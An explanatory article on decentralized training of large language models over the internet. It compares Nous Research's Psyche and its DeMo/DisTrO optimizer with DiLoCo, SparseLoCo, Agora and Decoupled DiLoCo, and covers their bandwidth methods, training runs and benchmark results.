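# Psyche Network compared with other decentralized AI training projects

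## What is Psyche, and how does it train a model over the internet?

Psyche is a network for training large language models on computers in different places, connected by ordinary internet links. Nous Research, an American company that publishes open AI models, announced it in January 2025. A program on the Solana blockchain, a public ledger that many independent computers maintain, coordinates the participants.

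Most language models are trained in large data centres, where thousands of processors exchange data over dedicated high-speed links. Few organisations can afford such a centre. Decentralized training means training one model on machines in many places, often with different owners. Its supporters hope it will let smaller groups pool their hardware and build models that no single company controls. It also matters to governments. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) notes that many proposals for regulating AI assume the biggest training runs will stay in facilities that officials can find.

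Other groups besides Nous are working on training models over the internet. Prime Intellect, Pluralis Research and Gensyn are start-ups with their own networks or methods, Templar is a project on the Bittensor blockchain, and Google DeepMind developed DiLoCo, a method that several of the others use. All of them have to work around the slowness of the internet.

### The bandwidth problem

A language model is a large set of numbers, called parameters, that turn a stretch of text into a prediction of the next token (a word or a piece of one). Training begins with random parameters. The computer takes a batch of text, compares the model's predictions with the tokens that come next, and calculates how to change each parameter to reduce the error. This list of changes is called the gradient, and it has one entry per parameter, so a model with 40 billion parameters has a gradient of 40 billion numbers.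 A rule called the optimizer then uses the gradient to update the parameters. A long run repeats this cycle hundreds of thousands of times, each time with a new batch.

The usual way to spread the work is data parallelism. Every node (one participating machine or small cluster) holds a complete copy of the model and trains it on different text. After each batch, the nodes average their gradients, which is quick inside a data centre. They then all apply the same update to the model, so the copies stay identical.

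Home internet connections are too slow to exchange the full gradient of a large model. Epoch AI assumes a typical upload speed of 60 megabits a second and allows ten minutes for each exchange, enough to transfer 36 billion bits. Half of that goes to sending and half to receiving, and each entry of the gradient takes 32 bits, so the model can have only about 600 million parameters. At the same speed, a model with 40 billion parameters would need about twelve hours per exchange. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, would need eight days per exchange and 5,000 years for the whole run of 235,000 updates.

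Nodes can exchange less data by communicating less often or by sending less each time. In DiLoCo, nodes train alone for many steps and then merge their changes. Nous instead reduced the amount sent each time, and its nodes still share data after every step.

### How DeMo shrinks an update

The method behind Psyche is an optimizer with the name DeMo, short for decoupled momentum. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DeMo*, describe it as a replacement for any optimizer that uses momentum. Momentum is a running average of past gradients, and it smooths out the noise of individual batches. In ordinary data parallelism all nodes have the same momentum, because they all work from the same averaged gradient. DeMo drops that requirement. One training step goes like this:

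1. Each node computes a gradient *g* from its own batch and adds it to its own momentum *m*, so that *m* becomes *βm + g*. The constant *β* is slightly below 1 and makes old gradients fade.
2. The node cuts *m* into chunks, for example squares of 64 by 64 numbers, and applies the discrete cosine transform to each. The transform rewrites the 4,096 numbers of a chunk as the strengths of 4,096 wave patterns, from slow to fast.
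3. In each chunk the node picks the *k* strongest components and sends the other nodes a list of their values and positions.
4. It subtracts all or part of what it sent from *m*. Whatever it did not send stays in *m*, where it can build up until a later step sends it.
5. Every node combines the lists, reverses the transform to get an approximate update *Q*, and changes the parameters *w* to *w − ηQ*, where *η* sets the size of the step.

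JPEG image files use the same transform, and Nous Research's *Democratizing AI* uses the comparison. JPEG consistently compresses the fast patterns more, since the eye barely notices their loss. DeMo instead selects the strongest components wherever they are, because always favouring the same positions would bias the training.

When Peng and colleagues left out the subtraction in step 4, the nodes kept picking the same components and the model learned less well. Subtracting everything worked better, and subtracting only a fifth worked better still. Picking the largest raw entries of the momentum, without the transform, also gave worse results. One likely reason is that a raw entry changes a single parameter, while a wave pattern nudges a whole chunk of them.

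In the main experiments, the team trained models of 300 million and 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, once with DeMo and once with AdamW, the standard optimizer. For the smaller model, DeMo reduced the data sent per step from 637 megabytes to 7.5, a factor of 85, with no loss of accuracy on three common benchmarks. At 1 billion parameters, the best trade-off reduced it from about 2,400 megabytes to 55, a factor of 44, and DeMo scored higher than AdamW on two of the benchmarks. On Epoch AI's 60-megabit line, uploading 55 megabytes takes about seven seconds, while uploading the AdamW gradient would take more than five minutes.

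In a harder test, the team trained 300-million-parameter models on less data, 20 tokens per parameter, and this time tuned AdamW thoroughly, trying eight learning rates and five values of a second setting. DeMo still beat DiLoCo at similar levels of compression with eight nodes, but it fell behind AdamW at an equal number of updates, so the paper's closing claim of "no noticeable slowdown" looks too strong. DeMo greatly reduces traffic but learns somewhat less per step, which may well be a good trade-off for anyone without a data centre.

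Downloads are another weak point, because each node sends one short list but has to fetch a list from every other node. If a node keeps 32 of the 4,096 components in each chunk, it sends 128 times less data, but with eight nodes it receives only 16 times less. With 24 nodes, it would receive only about five times less. Peng and colleagues say they designed DeMo for a small number of data centres, each acting as one large node.

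### What Psyche adds

DisTrO is Nous's name for the family of optimizers that grew out of DeMo, and Psyche runs a version of it with two changes.

Nodes can send only the sign and position of each component, leaving out its size. According to Nous Research, the sizes carry practically no useful information, and dropping them makes the messages more than three times smaller. Nous Research's *Announcing Nous Psyche on Solana* claims that DisTrO as a whole achieves a compression of 1,000 to 10,000 times at every step. That is far above the factors of 44 and 85 in the DeMo experiments, which are safer to rely on because they are published measurements.

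Psyche also overlaps training with communication. In the original scheme, a node finishes a step, then waits for everyone's results and applies them before starting the next. On Psyche, the node starts the next step immediately. It produces an update in step 0, exchanges it during step 1 and applies it at step 2. Updates are therefore slightly out of date when applied, but the processors don't sit idle. Nous expects the overlap to work better as models grow, because larger models take longer to compute each step, while message size grows more slowly than model size. If that holds, the connection will no longer be the bottleneck.

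### One epoch on the network

Psyche's coordinator is a smart contract on the Solana blockchain (a program that the blockchain's computers run and whose state anyone can inspect). It keeps the list of participants, moves the run from one phase to the next and supplies the random numbers that decide which node trains on which data. The nodes exchange training updates with each other, not through the blockchain, using a networking library called Iroh. Iroh identifies each machine by a cryptographic key instead of an internet address, so a node remains identifiable when it changes networks. It makes a direct connection in about 90 percent of cases, even through firewalls, and uses relays for the rest.

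The participating machines are called clients. A run is divided into epochs. On Psyche, an epoch is a block of perhaps 500 training steps, though elsewhere in machine learning the word means one pass through all the data. At the start of each epoch, the run waits until enough clients have connected. The clients then load the current model, either from Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, or from other clients, which can each supply some of the layers.

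The coordinator then publishes a random seed, each client uses it to work out which data to train on, and the clients train and share their results. At every step, some clients also serve as witnesses. They record in a Bloom filter whose results have arrived and send it to the coordinator. A Bloom filter is a compact data structure that never misses an item it contains but occasionally reports one it doesn't. If enough witnesses agree, the next step begins. This process checks whether results arrived, but checking whether a client trained honestly is a separate and harder problem. At the end of the epoch, a few clients save the model, and the cycle starts over.

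Nodes join and leave at the boundary between epochs. Nous chose this so that owners of idle hardware could lend it for a few hours and withdraw it when a better-paid job came along. When a node disappears in the middle of an epoch, clients that receive nothing from it report this to the coordinator. After enough reports, the coordinator drops the node and other clients train on its share of the data. If the number of clients falls below the minimum, the run saves its state and pauses until more join.

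The hardware a client needs depends on the size of the model, because data parallelism requires every node to hold the whole model and the optimizer's data. For a 40-billion-parameter model, Nous's minimum was one Nvidia HGX or DGX server, which typically has eight data-centre processors. *Lambda's new strategic partnership with Nous Research*, by LambdaClass, the engineering firm that helped to build Psyche, mentions gaming PCs, but a gaming PC could only help train a far smaller model.

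### From the 15B test to Consilience

Nous Research ran its first public test in December 2024, before it announced the network. Using Psyche's code, it trained a 15-billion-parameter model for more than 11,000 steps on hardware from Oracle, Lambda Labs, Crusoe, Northern Data and the Andromeda Cluster. Nous reports that adding nodes during the run sped up the training and that failures of individual nodes did no harm. Because all the hardware came from professional providers, the test covered long distances and node dropouts, but not home internet connections or computers run by strangers.

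The first run on the network itself began in May 2025, when Nous launched Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model that it planned to train on 20 trillion tokens. The model used DeepSeek V3's memory-saving attention mechanism but not its division into specialised "experts", so every parameter takes part in every prediction. The data were 14 trillion tokens of web text from FineWeb, 4 trillion from its multilingual companion FineWeb-2, and code from The Stack v2, repeated to reach 1 trillion tokens.

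Nous wanted a model that represented human writing as a whole, and it had no interest in what it called "the benchmaxxing game", so it planned to release the raw model first and an annealed version afterwards. Annealing is a last phase of training on selected high-quality text that raises test scores and makes a model easier to use.

Consilience never got near its planned 20 trillion tokens. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports testing a checkpoint trained on 1.2 trillion, or 6 percent of the plan. The paper still calls the run "ongoing", but Nous had ended it months before. The last Consilience checkpoint on the Psyche Foundation's model list is from August 14, 2025, and only much smaller models follow it, so training probably stopped around then. A post titled "Psyche - Future Directions" appeared on Nous Research's *Updates & Announcements* forum on October 9.

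Nous Research gave its official reason for stopping the run in *The Next Phase of Psyche*. The run had shown that training at this size works over the internet, and the company now wanted to move "from provability to performance", that is, to make models that people would want to use. This is surely partly true, but it is a generous way to describe stopping at 6 percent. Nous doesn't mention the run's pace or the checkpoint's quality. If the run lasted from mid-May to mid-August, it covered about 0.4 trillion tokens a month, and the full plan would have taken more than four years. The checkpoint was also weak for its size, scoring below Prime Intellect's 10-billion-parameter INTELLECT-1 on all seven benchmarks that Lidin and colleagues ran.

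Nous next used Psyche to train several models of 4 billion parameters in parallel on different mixtures of public datasets, to find a recipe for later, larger models. The names on the model list show that one model uses only FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational web pages, while others add general web text, PDF documents, code or mathematics. These models were smaller than Consilience and used specialised data that Nous had deliberately avoided for Consilience. Nous also rewrote the training software so that Psyche could handle other kinds of model and do post-training, the later stage that teaches a finished model to follow instructions or to reason.

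### Hermes 4.3

Psyche's first production model was Hermes 4.3, a 36-billion-parameter model that Nous released in December 2025. Nous made it by post-training Seed-OSS-36B-Base, which the Chinese company ByteDance had pre-trained. Nous ran the post-training twice, once centrally with AdamW and once on Psyche with DisTrO. According to Nous Research's *Introducing Hermes 4.3*, the Psyche run used 24 nodes in data centres across the open internet and averaged 144,000 tokens a second, or 6,000 per node. Computation took long enough to hide all of the communication, so Psyche was about as fast as central training would have been. This is good evidence that overlapping communication with computation works, at least between data centres.

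The model card, Nous Research's *Hermes 4.3 36B*, gives these scores for the two versions:

| Benchmark | Subject | Psyche | Central |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 24 | contest mathematics | 71.9 | 70.6 |
| AIME 25 | contest mathematics | 69.3 | 66.8 |
| MATH-500 | contest mathematics | 93.8 | 92.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | graduate-level science | 65.5 | 64.8 |
| MMLU | general knowledge | 87.7 | 86.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | general knowledge, harder | 80.7 | 79.7 |
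| BBH | mixed reasoning puzzles | 86.4 | 84.7 |
| DROP | reading and arithmetic | 83.5 | 81.6 |
| MuSR | reasoning about stories | 69.7 | 64.7 |
| OBQA | elementary science | 96.6 | 91.8 |
| IFEval | following instructions | 77.9 | 73.9 |
| SimpleQA | short factual questions | 6.0 | 5.6 |

The Psyche version leads on all twelve benchmarks, by about two points on average. This doesn't show that DisTrO is the better optimizer, because Nous reports only one model of each kind, and two runs of the same recipe can differ by a point or two. Most of the gaps are about that size, and AIME 24 and AIME 25 have only 30 questions each, so a single question is worth more than three points. The central version may also have had less suitable settings. Still, the result is good evidence that compressed, slightly stale updates don't ruin post-training at this scale.

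It provides much less evidence about pre-training, the first and far longer stage, in which a model acquires most of its knowledge from general text. ByteDance had already pre-trained the model by conventional means. Post-training makes comparatively small changes to a model that is already good, and small errors in the updates have little time to add up. The evidence is thinner for pre-training, which starts from random parameters and continues for trillions of tokens. It consists of the DeMo comparisons with AdamW, at up to 1 billion parameters, and Consilience, for which the model list shows no centrally trained counterpart. Nous's newest model does not add to this evidence, since Nous Research's *Introducing Arete-27B* (2026) again describes the post-training of another company's model, this time Alibaba's.

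## How do the other projects' methods differ from Psyche's, and who borrowed from whom?

Psyche's nodes share a small, heavily compressed message after every training step. The other projects send something different or send it less often:

| Method | Developer and main run | What a node sends | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| DisTrO | Nous Research, Consilience | the strongest components of its momentum | every step |
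| DiLoCo | Google DeepMind; Prime Intellect used it for INTELLECT-1 | the change in every parameter | every 100 steps |
| SparseLoCo | Templar, Covenant-72B | the largest 1 in 64 parameter changes | every 30 steps |
| Agora | Pluralis Research, Pluralis-8B | compressed intermediate results, plus 5% of its parameters | every batch, plus every 20 steps |
| Decoupled DiLoCo | Google DeepMind, internal tests | one of 24 parts of the model | every step |

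### DiLoCo and INTELLECT-1

Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, in 2023. Like Psyche's method, it is a form of data parallelism. With *M* nodes, one round goes like this:

1. All nodes start from the same parameters *θ*.
2. Each node takes *H* inner steps on its own data with an ordinary optimizer such as AdamW. Node *i* ends up with parameters *θᵢ*.
3. Each node computes its pseudo-gradient, *Δᵢ = θ − θᵢ*, and the nodes average them: *Δ = (Δ₁ + … + Δ_M) / M*.
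4. An outer optimizer with momentum *u* treats the average as if it were a gradient. It changes *u* to *μu + Δ* and then *θ* to *θ − η(Δ + μu)*, where *μ* sets how slowly old changes fade and *η* sets the step size.

With *μ* at 0 and *η* at 1, the new parameters would be the average of the nodes' parameters. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original experiments produced much better models with momentum than with this plain averaging. Those experiments also showed that nodes could take up to 500 inner steps between merges with only a small loss of quality.

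Prime Intellect reimplemented DiLoCo as open-source software, OpenDiLoCo, in 2024, and later that year used the method to train the 10-billion-parameter INTELLECT-1. The nodes took 100 inner steps per round and sent each entry of the pseudo-gradient in 8 bits instead of 32, which together reduced traffic 400-fold compared with sending a full gradient at every step. Each message was still about 10 gigabytes, because DiLoCo reduces only how often nodes communicate. A round consisted of about 38 minutes of training and 8.3 minutes of communication, so the processors spent 82.1% of the time computing.

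Letting nodes train alone for so long also makes learning less efficient, and the inefficiency grows with the number of nodes. Using results from *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025), Epoch AI estimates that going from one node to eight is equivalent to cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. If that trend continued, training on 10,000 nodes would need about six times as much compute as centralized training.

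One likely reason is that the nodes' pseudo-gradients point in almost unrelated directions, as Douillard, Rush and colleagues found, so they partly cancel out when averaged. With 16 nodes, the average is only about a quarter as long as each pseudo-gradient.

Charles and colleagues themselves are more optimistic. They found that well-tuned DiLoCo gains more from larger models than ordinary data parallelism does, and can outperform it even on small ones. This is compatible with Epoch AI's estimate because that estimate compares DiLoCo on eight nodes with DiLoCo on one. However, in a 2025 study discussed by Douillard, Rush and colleagues, Acker and colleagues got worse models from their version of DiLoCo than from data parallelism.

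### SparseLoCo

Templar's SparseLoCo keeps DiLoCo's rounds and compresses the messages. To train the 72-billion-parameter Covenant-72B, each node took 30 inner steps, computed its pseudo-gradient and cut it into chunks of 4,096 numbers. It sent only the 64 largest numbers from each chunk, using 2 bits for each value and 12 to identify its position among the 4,096. A chunk therefore took 896 bits, about 146 times less than the 131,072 needed to send every number at 32 bits. Lidin and colleagues calculate that a more efficient code could store each position in about 7.4 bits, but they found that the extra processing outweighed the savings.

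Each SparseLoCo node has a buffer for whatever it didn't send. It shrinks the buffer by 5% and adds it to its next pseudo-gradient. The buffer also stores the rounding errors, which matter a lot at 2 bits. Douillard, Rush and colleagues tried rounding whole pseudo-gradients. At 4 bits the model's error rose by only 0.09%, but at 2 bits it rose by 32%. SparseLoCo probably works at 2 bits because it sends only the largest values and corrects the rounding errors later.

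A compressed update for 72 billion parameters is about 2 gigabytes. Spread over 30 steps, that is about 66 megabytes per step, not much more than the 55 megabytes DeMo sent for a 1-billion-parameter model. The nodes upload their updates to Cloudflare's online storage and download each other's from there, so they don't need direct connections to one another. SparseLoCo has the same weakness with downloads as DeMo, but Templar limited the downloads by using at most 20 nodes' updates per round.

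Covenant-72B spent 94.5% of its time computing, with 20 minutes of training and about 70 seconds of communication per round. That is well above INTELLECT-1's 82.1%, even though Covenant-72B's model was seven times larger and its nodes merged their work every 30 steps instead of every 100. The two runs used different chips, which complicates the comparison. An earlier SparseLoCo test with 15 nodes and an 8-billion-parameter model is a closer match to INTELLECT-1, and it reached 95.7%.

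Ordinary connections probably could not achieve this, though. Lidin and colleagues give limits of 110 megabits a second for uploads and 500 for downloads. At those speeds, uploading 2 gigabytes would take more than two minutes, and downloading the updates of 19 other nodes would take about ten. The reported 70 seconds would be consistent with connections about eight times faster, so Lidin and colleagues may have written megabits where they meant megabytes. If the limits were in megabits, the processors would have spent less than two thirds of the time computing.

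### Agora

Psyche, DiLoCo and SparseLoCo all require each node to hold the whole model. Pluralis Research instead uses pipeline parallelism, which divides the model's layers among the nodes. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes the system and its first public run, Pluralis-8B.

They split the model's 32 layers into seven stages and gave each stage to several nodes. A program called a trainer, which needs no graphics card, sends a passage of text to a node in the first stage, gets back the activations (the intermediate numbers that one layer passes to the next) and forwards them to a node in the second stage, and so on through the stages. The last stage compares the model's predictions with the actual text. The trainer then sends the error signal through the same nodes in reverse order, and each node computes the gradient for its own layers. Faster nodes get more passages,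 and trainers skip nodes that don't respond.

For a passage of 4,096 tokens, Pluralis-8B produces 4,096 × 5,120 activations, or 671 megabits, at each boundary between stages. Sending them over a 200-megabit-per-second connection takes more than three seconds, while a middle stage typically processes the passage in less than 0.3 seconds.

Pluralis reduced the data sent between nodes about 100-fold by building the compression into the model. It restricted the layers so that everything they add to the activations lies in the same 51 of 5,120 possible directions. A node can then send 51 numbers per token, and the receiver can reconstruct the rest exactly because both nodes already have the fixed part that comes from the token and its position. The restriction makes the model less flexible, with 8.6 billion trainable parameters instead of about 12 billion.

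Nodes that hold the same stage train on different passages, so their copies drift apart. Every 20 steps they average 5% of their parameters, a different 5% each time, so every parameter has been averaged after 400 steps. The averaging runs in the background while training continues. When the result arrives, a node adds the difference between the average and its own earlier values to its current parameters, which preserves what it learned in the meantime. Avraham and colleagues chose to average parameters because they change slowly, so a slightly old average is still useful, whereas a gradient goes out of date much sooner. In their earlier system, Node0, nodes exchanged compressed gradients and had to wait for each other at every step.

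This lets Pluralis use consumer graphics cards. A node in a middle stage holds only four layers and keeps the optimizer's data in the computer's main memory, so a card with 24 gigabytes is enough. Under Psyche's design, the same card would have to hold the entire model. At 16 bits per number, the 8.6 billion parameters and their gradients would take up 17 gigabytes each, too much for the card. Pluralis can also train a larger model by adding stages, without needing larger cards. Volunteers still needed 80 gigabytes of main memory, more than most home computers have, and Pluralis ran the heavier first and last stages on its own machines.

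Agora's weak point is delay, because each passage makes a round trip between trainer and node at every stage. Nodes with slower response times processed fewer passages, while bandwidth above the required 200 megabits a second made no difference. Per unit of theoretical computing power, the run processed 63% as many tokens as a conventional cluster training a Llama model of similar size. This figure is not comparable with Covenant-72B's 94.5%, which measures only the share of time the processors were busy.

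Larger models should help, because doubling a model's width doubles the activations but quadruples the computation, leaving more time to send each number. It is less clear how much the compression harms learning at this scale. Pluralis-8B learned almost as well as a centrally trained reference model, but the reference used the same compression and sparse averaging, so the comparison shows that unreliable machines did little harm but gives little evidence about the compression's effect.

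### Decoupled DiLoCo

DeepMind has revised DiLoCo twice. Streaming DiLoCo, from January 2025, divides the model into fragments and merges them at different times while training continues. This removes the long pauses for communication and spreads the traffic evenly. But the nodes still have to keep pace with one another, so a single broken machine can hold up the whole run.

Decoupled DiLoCo, which DeepMind announced in April 2026, removes this dependence. Each node, called a learner, is a group of chips that holds a complete copy of the model and trains without waiting for the others. A central synchronizer merges one fragment at a time. It waits until a minimum number of learners, the quorum, have reported their progress, then fetches the fragment from them. It gives more weight to learners that have processed more text, applies the outer optimizer and sends the result to all learners.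 A learner that was offline catches up when it returns.

In most of the experiments the quorum was a single learner. Douillard, Rush and colleagues tested the effect of quorum size on eight learners using two generations of Google's TPU chips, running at different speeds. When the synchronizer waited for all eight, the chips did useful work 84% of the time. With a quorum of one, the figure rose to 100%, but the average score on image benchmarks fell from 37.6 to 25.7, because the synchronizer often merged the work of only one learner. Adding a short grace period after the quorum, in which other learners could still report, raised the score to 37.0 without leaving any chips idle.

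*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that, in simulations with eight data centres, the method needed 0.84 gigabits a second of bandwidth, against 198 for data parallelism. With frequent hardware failures, the chips did useful work 88% of the time, against 27% with data parallelism. The trained models had almost the same average benchmark scores, 64.1% with Decoupled DiLoCo and 64.4% with data parallelism.

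Both simulations somewhat favor Decoupled DiLoCo. The bandwidth comparison assumes that it sends 4-bit messages. With 16-bit messages it would need 3.3 gigabits a second, still 60 times less than data parallelism. The failure simulation assumes 1.2 million chips that each fail about once a year, and the 27% is for a system that can't continue with fewer chips after a failure. It is fairer to compare the 88% with the 58% reached by data parallelism that can continue.

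DeepMind also trained a 12-billion-parameter model with eight learners across four regions of the United States, over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits a second. Training was about as fast as with all the learners in one data centre, and more than 20 times faster than data parallelism over the same distances. The researchers call the comparison with data parallelism "somewhat contrived", since anyone planning a large run that way would reserve more bandwidth.

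Google owns all the hardware in these experiments, which makes its problem much easier than Psyche's. It doesn't have to pay participants, guard against cheating or accommodate home computers, and even its slowest connection was more than 30 times faster than a typical home upload. It can also rely on a central synchronizer, because it owns both the synchronizer and the learners. Google's aims also differ from Psyche's, since it wants to keep training through hardware failures, use spare capacity in distant data centres and combine old chips with new ones.

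### Who borrowed from whom

Most of these methods build on DiLoCo, which adapted inner and outer optimizers from federated learning, a way of training models on data that stays on users' devices. Prime Intellect adopted DiLoCo almost unchanged and added 8-bit messages. Templar kept the inner steps and pseudo-gradients but dropped the outer momentum. Templar's Gauntlet system also checks participants' work by evaluating their pseudo-gradients.

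SparseLoCo looks a lot like DeMo as well. Both methods pick the strongest entries from squares of 64 by 64 numbers and save the rest for later. Nous published DeMo in 2024, a year before SparseLoCo appeared, and the identical square size makes borrowing likely. But Lidin and colleagues mention DeMo only as the optimizer behind Consilience. Saving the unsent part is also an older technique, which Avraham and colleagues trace to 2014. SparseLoCo selects from the raw numbers, without DeMo's cosine transform.

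Prime Intellect and Pluralis also drew on earlier work by Max Ryabinin, who helped create Hivemind, an open-source library for training on unreliable machines, and led the work on SWARM, a 2023 method for pipeline parallelism over slow connections. Prime Intellect built OpenDiLoCo on Hivemind, and Ryabinin co-wrote the INTELLECT-1 report. Avraham and colleagues describe Agora's training scheme as "closest to SWARM parallelism", although they changed how nodes compress activations and keep their copies aligned. Parts of Agora's software, such as ModuleBackend, have the same names as parts of Hivemind, so Pluralis probably reused some of the code. Agora's sparse averaging comes from SPARTA, a method that Matt Beton and colleagues published in 2025.

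DeepMind's Decoupled DiLoCo paper, by Douillard, Rush and colleagues, cites some of the start-ups' work: SparseLoCo, Covenant-72B, a paper by Pluralis researchers and Gensyn's NoLoCo, a variant of DiLoCo in which nodes never all have to communicate at once. It cites neither DeMo nor any paper by Prime Intellect. The start-ups' work appears only in a survey of related work, and the main parts of Decoupled DiLoCo come from Google's own earlier research, so the start-ups seem to have borrowed more from DeepMind than it has from them.

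## How large were the pre-training runs, how good are the models, and what came next?

Prime Intellect, Nous, Templar and Pluralis have each pre-trained a language model over the internet. The largest of the four runs took about 18 times as much compute as the smallest:

| Run | Date | Parameters | Tokens | Nodes | Hardware per node | Compute (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | late 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | up to 14 at a time | 8 Nvidia H100s | 6 × 10²² |
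| Consilience | May to about August 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | – | at least one HGX or DGX server | 2.9 × 10²³ |
| Covenant-72B | 2025 to early 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | up to 20 at a time | at least 8 Nvidia B200s | 4.8 × 10²³ |
| Pluralis-8B | 2026 | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 330 over the whole run | mostly consumer graphics cards | 2.6 × 10²² |

The compute figures are estimates from a standard formula, 6 × parameters × tokens. Predicting one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and computing the gradient takes about four more. For Consilience, that gives 6 × 40 billion × 1.2 trillion, or about 2.9 × 10²³ operations. These figures don't measure model quality, since a run can use a lot of compute and still produce a weak model.

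The node counts are harder to compare because a Pluralis node was typically one graphics card, while a Covenant-72B node was a server with at least eight data-centre processors. Nous Research gave no node count when it announced the end of the Consilience run. Nous called Consilience the largest distributed pre-training run ever, in both parameters and data. Covenant-72B has since passed it in parameters and compute, but not in tokens.

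Covenant-72B's training schedule depended on how many participants joined. On average, 24.4 nodes submitted work in each round and the system used updates from 16.9 of them, below its limit of 20. At least 70 different participants contributed over the run. Midway through, Lidin and colleagues had too few nodes to reach their token target on time, so they lengthened the schedule by holding the learning rate (the size of the training steps) constant for 13,500 steps before letting it fall again. A company that rents a cluster doesn't have this problem because it knows in advance how much hardware it will have.

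### Pluralis-8B

Pluralis-8B is the smallest run in the table, but it had the least reliable hardware. Avraham and colleagues counted 669 node arrivals and 607 departures over 40 days, or about 15 departures a day. They contrast this with Meta's training of Llama 3 405B on 16,384 processors, which had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. Each interruption stopped Meta's whole run, while Agora kept training when a node left.

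The run sustained about 170,000 tokens a second. Avraham and colleagues also give its speed as 4.2 tokens per trillion operations of theoretical capacity, so the pooled hardware could in theory perform about 40,000 trillion operations a second, as many as about 41 H100s. Since the run was only 63% as efficient as a conventional cluster, about 26 H100s in one place, or little more than three standard servers, could have matched its speed. Pluralis has shown that volunteers with consumer cards can pre-train a model together, but they contributed a modest amount of computing power.

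Despite this turnover, the model's training loss (the average error of its predictions) ended close to that of the centralized reference. In further tests by Avraham and colleagues, using models of about 1 billion parameters, training tolerated nodes whose speeds differed by up to a factor of ten. It got worse only when fewer than about 85% of the nodes took part in the averaging, and it recovered fully once the system removed the failing nodes.

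### How good are the models?

Lidin and colleagues compared the other three models on seven multiple-choice benchmarks. They included three models from conventional data centres: two sizes of Meta's LLaMA-2, from 2023, and K2, a 65-billion-parameter model from the open-source project LLM360. None of the models saw worked examples first. The scores are percentages of correct answers, and the second column gives the score that guessing would produce:

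| Benchmark | Guessing | Consilience | INTELLECT-1 | Covenant-72B | LLaMA-2-7B | K2 | LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (school science, hard) | 25 | 31.1 | 44.8 | 56.8 | 45.1 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 25 | 55.8 | 71.8 | 80.9 | 73.8 | 76.0 | 79.6 |
| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 50 | 76.1 | 77.4 | 81.6 | 78.7 | 82.5 | 82.6 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 25 | 35.2 | 43.8 | 44.0 | 44.2 | 48.0 | 49.4 |
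| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 25 | 63.7 | 70.3 | 80.6 | 76.2 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
| WinoGrande (what an ambiguous word refers to) | 50 | 57.0 | 63.3 | 75.9 | 69.4 | 76.4 | 80.4 |
| MMLU (school and university subjects) | 25 | 24.2 | 32.7 | 67.1 | 41.7 | 65.5 | 65.6 |

Consilience used almost five times as much compute as INTELLECT-1 but scored lower on all seven tests, and its MMLU score was no better than guessing. A lack of training text for its size can't explain these poor results, since Consilience was trained on 30 tokens per parameter, compared with only 15 for Covenant-72B.

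One likely reason is that Nous stopped the run at 6 percent of its planned length. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training, which often improves a model noticeably. Consilience had probably not reached that stage, and it never had the final phase on high-quality data that Nous had planned.

Covenant-72B gives some idea of how much such a final phase helps. Lidin and colleagues tested the model before and after training it on 14.2 billion tokens of selected text. Its MMLU score rose from 62.5 to 67.1, and no other score changed by more than a point. A similar effect would still have left Consilience far behind INTELLECT-1 on school science. But Covenant-72B's learning rate had already fallen before its final phase, so the comparison probably understates how much Consilience would have gained.

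The training data also differed. About a quarter of Consilience's planned mixture was multilingual text or code, which helps little on English-language tests. Consilience trails INTELLECT-1 by 14 and 16 points on the two ARC tests but by only 1.3 on PIQA. An optimizer that generally harmed learning would probably have lowered all the scores more evenly, so the uneven gaps fit a difference in data better.

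The evaluation may also be a source of error. Covenant AI, the company behind Templar, competes with Nous, and its researchers had to run Consilience on different software from the other models because their usual program didn't support its architecture. Such details can affect results. INTELLECT-1 and K2, for example, needed a setting that put a start marker before each text, as in their training. Nothing suggests that Lidin and colleagues treated Consilience unfairly, but an independent test would be more convincing.

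For these reasons, the scores don't isolate the effect of DeMo. That would take a second model with the same architecture, data and number of steps, trained with AdamW. Early stopping and data probably explain much of the gap, but it is large enough that the compression may also have done some harm. Consilience isn't evidence that DeMo works well at 40 billion parameters.

INTELLECT-1 looks more competitive. LLaMA-2-7B beat it on all seven tests, but by two points or less on four of them, and LLaMA-2-7B used 1.4 times as much compute.

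Covenant-72B is the best of the three. It beat K2 on three tests with 13% less compute, and LLaMA-2-70B on two with 43% less. It led on MMLU only because of the final phase, before which its score of 62.5 was below both of theirs. Lidin and colleagues attribute its weaker results mainly to differences in data and training recipe. The same differences could explain its stronger results, especially against LLaMA-2, which wasn't trained on the newer web dataset that Templar used. The comparison shows that SparseLoCo can produce a good model at this size, but not how much the method reduces quality.

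Results were again mixed after post-training. The chat version of Covenant-72B scored 64.7 on IFEval, which tests instruction following, against 45.5 for K2's chat version. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, it scored 63.9 against K2's 79.0, and on MuSR, which tests reasoning about stories, it scored slightly below even the chat version of LLaMA-2-7B.

These comparison models are also old. Covenant-72B's chat version scored 40.9 on the harder knowledge test MMLU-Pro. Hermes 4.3, which Nous built on ByteDance's conventionally pre-trained model, scored 80.7 with half as many parameters. The test conditions differed, and Hermes can reason at length before it answers, but test conditions alone can't explain a 40-point gap. A group that wants a useful model is much better off starting from someone else's pre-trained model than pre-training its own.

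### The distance to the frontier

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs over the internet had used about a thousandth of the compute of the largest models of the time, such as xAI's Grok 4. Compute for internet training had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold for frontier models. If both trends continued, the gap would shrink by a factor of four each year and close after five and a half years, in 2031.

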